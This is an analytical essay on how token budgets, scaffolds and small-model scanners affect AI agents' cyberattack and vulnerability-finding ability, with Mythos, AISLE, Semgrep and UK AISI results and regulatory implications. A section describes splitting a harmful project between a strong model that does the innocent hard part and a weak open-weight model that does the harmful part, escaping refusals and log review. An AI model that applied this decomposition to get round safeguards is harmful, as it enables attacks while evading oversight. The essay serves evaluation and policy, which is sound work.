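The simplest change to a system is to let the model work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK institute study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance followed roughly

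score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of tokens)

so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount, *b*. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains hadn't levelled off. An improvement of that size would take an agent from 10 completed steps of a 32-step attack to about 16. Another six steps would then need a billion tokens, if the pattern continued that far.

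The person running the agent needs money but no technical skill to get this improvement, so a safeguard failure exposes it to a well-funded attacker. A test with a small budget would miss it. The UK AI Security Institute found that about 8% of the tasks in a set of narrower hacking tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million.

A larger token budget doesn't help all models equally. The UK AI Security Institute found that each new generation did better than the last with the same number of tokens, and The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models also gained more from a larger budget. An older model may just repeat a mistake with its extra tokens. The institute can't say precisely how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and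 how much from the model, but a comparison of models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the ability to benefit from a long run belongs largely to the model.

### The same model in a different scaffold

Studies of scaffolds disagree about how much they matter. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the evaluation group's own scaffolds with those that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for their models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is little more than a loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Neither company's scaffold enabled Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 to complete longer tasks than METR's default scaffolds did.

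The security company Semgrep found a much larger effect in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The test used four codebases with 144 confirmed flaws of one type, in which a program lets users open records that aren't theirs. Semgrep measured recall, the share of these flaws that a system finds. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. In the worst one, Sol found fewer flaws than Claude Mythos, which found 20 of the 144 (13.9%).

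Semgrep concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model, but its own figures support this only narrowly. Among models without a specialised scaffold, recall ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 38.2% for Claude Opus 5, a 5.7-fold difference. Semgrep acknowledges that one of the scaffolds in the comparison is its own product.

Mythos's low score of 13.9% is hard to interpret. Semgrep could run the model only inside Anthropic's code security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and graded its answers by a different method than it used for the others. The score therefore measures how that product did on one type of flaw, and is weak evidence of how well the model would do in a scaffold built for the task.

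METR's and Semgrep's results may both be right. METR compared general-purpose scaffolds on tasks where the agent knows what it has to do, while Semgrep's product chooses which parts of a large codebase the model reads. A scaffold probably matters most when it supplies something the model lacks, such as knowledge of where to look. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined scaffolds using a public leaderboard of agents and also found large effects in some cases. They write that asking which scaffold someone is running can make nearly as much sense as asking which model.

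### AISLE's small models

The most widely cited evidence that a dangerous capability belongs to the system around the model comes from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking, and published some of the flaws the model had found. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, gave the relevant code to much smaller models.

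The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. Fort showed eight models the faulty function, with some explanation of where its input came from, and asked each for a security assessment. The models had no tools and answered in a single step. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its weights per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

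Fort then asked how an attacker might use the flaw. The models gave plausible outlines, but none came up with Mythos's solution to the hardest practical problem. Some proposed other solutions, which nobody tested.

Only one of eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, produced a complete explanation of a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Kimi K2 produced a partial one. Qwen3-32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. On a third test, a short piece of code that looks dangerous but isn't, several small models did better than larger and more expensive ones. Fort calls this pattern, in which no single model is best at everything, a "jagged frontier".

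After publication, a reader noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when shown the repaired code. Fort tested six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

Serious flaws are rare, as are harmful requests, so false alarms would outnumber real flaws even at a low false alarm rate. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5% of safe functions will raise about 50 false alarms for each real flaw. Repaired code is especially hard to judge because it closely resembles the faulty version, so 12 out of 18 probably overstates the problem for ordinary code.

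Fort took the false alarms as support for his argument, since they show why the model needs a checking system around it. *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple one. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on each file. A second step uses the briefing to look for flaws, and a third reviews each finding several times and discards the doubtful ones. The scanner reads everything rather than deciding what to read next, and it doesn't run any code.

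Three models appeared in both of Fort's experiments on the FreeBSD flaw. The table shows how many of three runs each model got right, first when given only the relevant function and then when the scanner had to search the whole 1,653-line file.

| Model | Function only: found the flaw | Function only: accepted the repair | Scanner: found the flaw | Scanner: accepted the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
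| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-OSS-20b always raised a false alarm without the scanner and never did with it, although its weights hadn't changed. The scanner didn't help Qwen3-32B, which missed the flaw twice in the longer file. The comparison slightly overstates the scanner's benefit, because Fort counted a repair as accepted if the scanner reported nothing about that flaw, even if it raised a false alarm about something else.

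Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the automatic review. The team checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings using coding assistants and human judgement, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a previously unfixed bug. The scan also found a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing when Fort published.

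The scans of FreeBSD and OpenBSD and all the comparisons cost less than $100 in model fees. That excludes the labour of checking the findings, and Fort doesn't say exactly how many of the 30 to 40 were false. The scanner also reliably found only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had discovered with its full commercial system, and some of those flaws were not found by any of the models.

### Is recognising a flaw enough?

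Recognising a flaw is only one stage of an attack. As a rough approximation,

chance of a working attack = chance of looking in the right place × chance of recognising the flaw × chance of turning it into an exploit

Fort chose the function for the models in the first experiment, which set the first figure to 100%. The experiment also left out the third stage. If a small model has chances of 2%, 90% and 5% at the three stages, it will succeed 0.09% of the time. A scanner that reads every file can raise the first figure to 100% and the total to 4.5%, 50 times higher. But the total can't go above 5% without a model or tool that is better at writing exploits.

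The hints went beyond the choice of function. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester notes that Fort's OpenBSD prompt directed the models to the kind of behaviour that caused the flaw. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Mythos a general-purpose coding scaffold and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Fort acknowledges the hints but replies that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. He adds that Anthropic's own scaffold ranked files by how promising they looked and checked the results, so Mythos had some help too.

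Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing matters by asking five models to find the same two flaws, eight times each, with a simple prompt. Given the whole file, the models ranked the right function first in only 3 of 80 attempts. Given only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt, though none gave all the details. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Opus 4.6 usually found two of its three necessary conditions, and Gemini missed it every time.

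According to the penetration tester's essay, the models mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the function to them. That is a fair description of their attempts to fully explain the OpenBSD flaw, but it is too harsh for the FreeBSD flaw, where Semgrep's results largely agree with Fort's.

Both companies gave GPT-5.4 the whole FreeBSD file, so its results can be compared directly. It found the flaw in all three runs with Fort's scanner and in two of eight runs with Semgrep's simple prompt. If the scanner made no difference, a result this favourable to it would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The companies also graded answers differently, and Fort already knew about the flaw when he tested the scanner on it. The comparison still suggests that a simple scaffold can help a great deal with searching, and the new FreeBSD bugs show that the scanner can find flaws its makers didn't know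 about.

A third company, Vidoc Security, used a coding agent with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus missed it all eight times. The agent may be the whole reason Opus succeeded, and may not have helped GPT-5.4 at all, though Vidoc might also have given more guidance than Semgrep did.

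Small models have lagged much further behind Mythos at writing exploits. The penetration tester cites ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. Mythos took complete control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, and GPT-5.5 in one or two. Fort concedes that exploit writing may require a leading model, but argues that defenders need to write exploits less often than they need to find and repair flaws. That may be true, but the ability to write exploits matters most when assessing what an attacker would gain from a failed safeguard.

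AISLE has a commercial reason to argue that the system matters more than the model, because it sells a system. The penetration tester also discovered that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who cited AISLE's work when he called Mythos marketing hype, advises the company. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and Anthropic sells access to models, so almost everyone who has measured this has a stake in the answer. Fort published his prompts, the models' answers and the scanner's code, so others can check his claims without trusting his motives.

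### Harm from models that are each safe

Someone can also cause harm by combining models, even if testers have judged each one safe. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that many harmful projects have a difficult part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is openly harmful. Someone can use a leading model for the difficult part, which requires a capable model but gives no grounds for refusal, and then use a weak open-weight model that can do the easy part and may not refuse it.

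Suppose the strong model completes the difficult part 90% of the time but always refuses the harmful part. The weak model completes the difficult part 5% of the time and the harmful part 80% of the time. Alone, the strong model never finishes the project and the weak one finishes it 4% of the time (5% × 80%). Together, they finish it 72% of the time (90% × 80%).

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to produce working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 300 combinations of program and flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus almost always refused and never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but succeeded only 2% of the time. Splitting the task between them raised the success rate to 43%. When one model did both parts, Llama succeeded 3% of the time and Opus still never did, so the gain came from combining the models' different strengths.

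The effect was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good at the task. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus. All of these models are now old, and no security expert checked the programs. But for four of the five weak models, the strongest of the three Claude models was the most useful partner, and the more capable weak models generally succeeded more often. Both weak and strong models have improved a lot since then.

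No safeguard has to fail for this to work, because the request to the strong model is innocent and its classifiers would correctly allow it. Log review could sometimes reveal a pattern across many requests. But if different companies run the two models, neither has logs of the whole project, and if the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer, nobody else has logs of the harmful part.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model can't assess a use it has no information about. It also partly supports the other side, because the strong model's skill is what makes the combination dangerous. Refusal tests would miss the risk, but a measure of capability gain that included combinations with other models could detect it.

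### What to test and what to regulate

If the danger lies mainly in the model, developers should test the weights before release with the safeguards off, using the best scaffold they can build and a large token budget. For difficult tasks, the UK AI Security Institute suggests several attempts, each with tens of millions of tokens. Regulators would then base their rules on the results and closely monitor who can obtain the weights.

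Even a careful score of this kind goes out of date, because better scaffolds or more computing may later raise the same model's score. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a floor, since solving the network shows that a model can do at least that much. A score is more useful when reported with the scaffold and budget used, so that others can judge how far it might rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to rules based on the amount of computing used to train a model, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that policymakers were converging on in 2024. The UK institute's measurements strengthen their objection, because they show that a user can improve a model's performance after training by paying for more tokens. A model below the threshold could be as dangerous as one above it if its user spends more.

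Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. Email filters, for example, catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to watch for misuse and report it. A reviewer who can look at hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model judging a single request.

Some of their advice has held up better than the evidence they gave for it. They judged in 2024, before small open-weight models could find old flaws in operating systems for a few dollars, that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. But they wanted red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, such as automating a long chain of attack steps. Zero Energy is a test of that kind, and when AISI published the results, the National Cyber Security Centre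 told organisations to reassess their defences.

They expected developers to avoid building the strongest possible attack system, because a company that found its model useful for hacking would have to admit it was releasing a dangerous product. So they wanted outsiders to lead the testing. OpenAI has since published a "critical" hacking rating for models it released, so the incentive to avoid such findings isn't overwhelming. Even so, the rating is more convincing because AISI reached a similar conclusion with a test OpenAI didn't design.

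OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra draws on both views. The company rates the model itself as critical and puts different systems around it for different users. The public gets tighter limits on hacking help, while approved security professionals can apply for a version that refuses less but is still monitored. A regulator who looked only at the public product would underestimate what a stolen copy or a failed classifier could expose, but the model's rating doesn't show whether the public safeguards work.

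That division isn't possible for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one chooses the scaffold, the budget and the safeguards. The developer can limit the capability only before release, so tests of the model itself matter most for open-weight models. Hosting rules would still cover companies that run such a model for others, but not people who run it themselves.

Both views also affect when to retest a model. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep red-teaming a model while it is in use, because any new release from another company could make a harmful combination possible. A rule requiring new tests only when a developer launched a new model would have covered neither the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview nor Fort's scanner, which anyone can now download and use with models that were already on sale.
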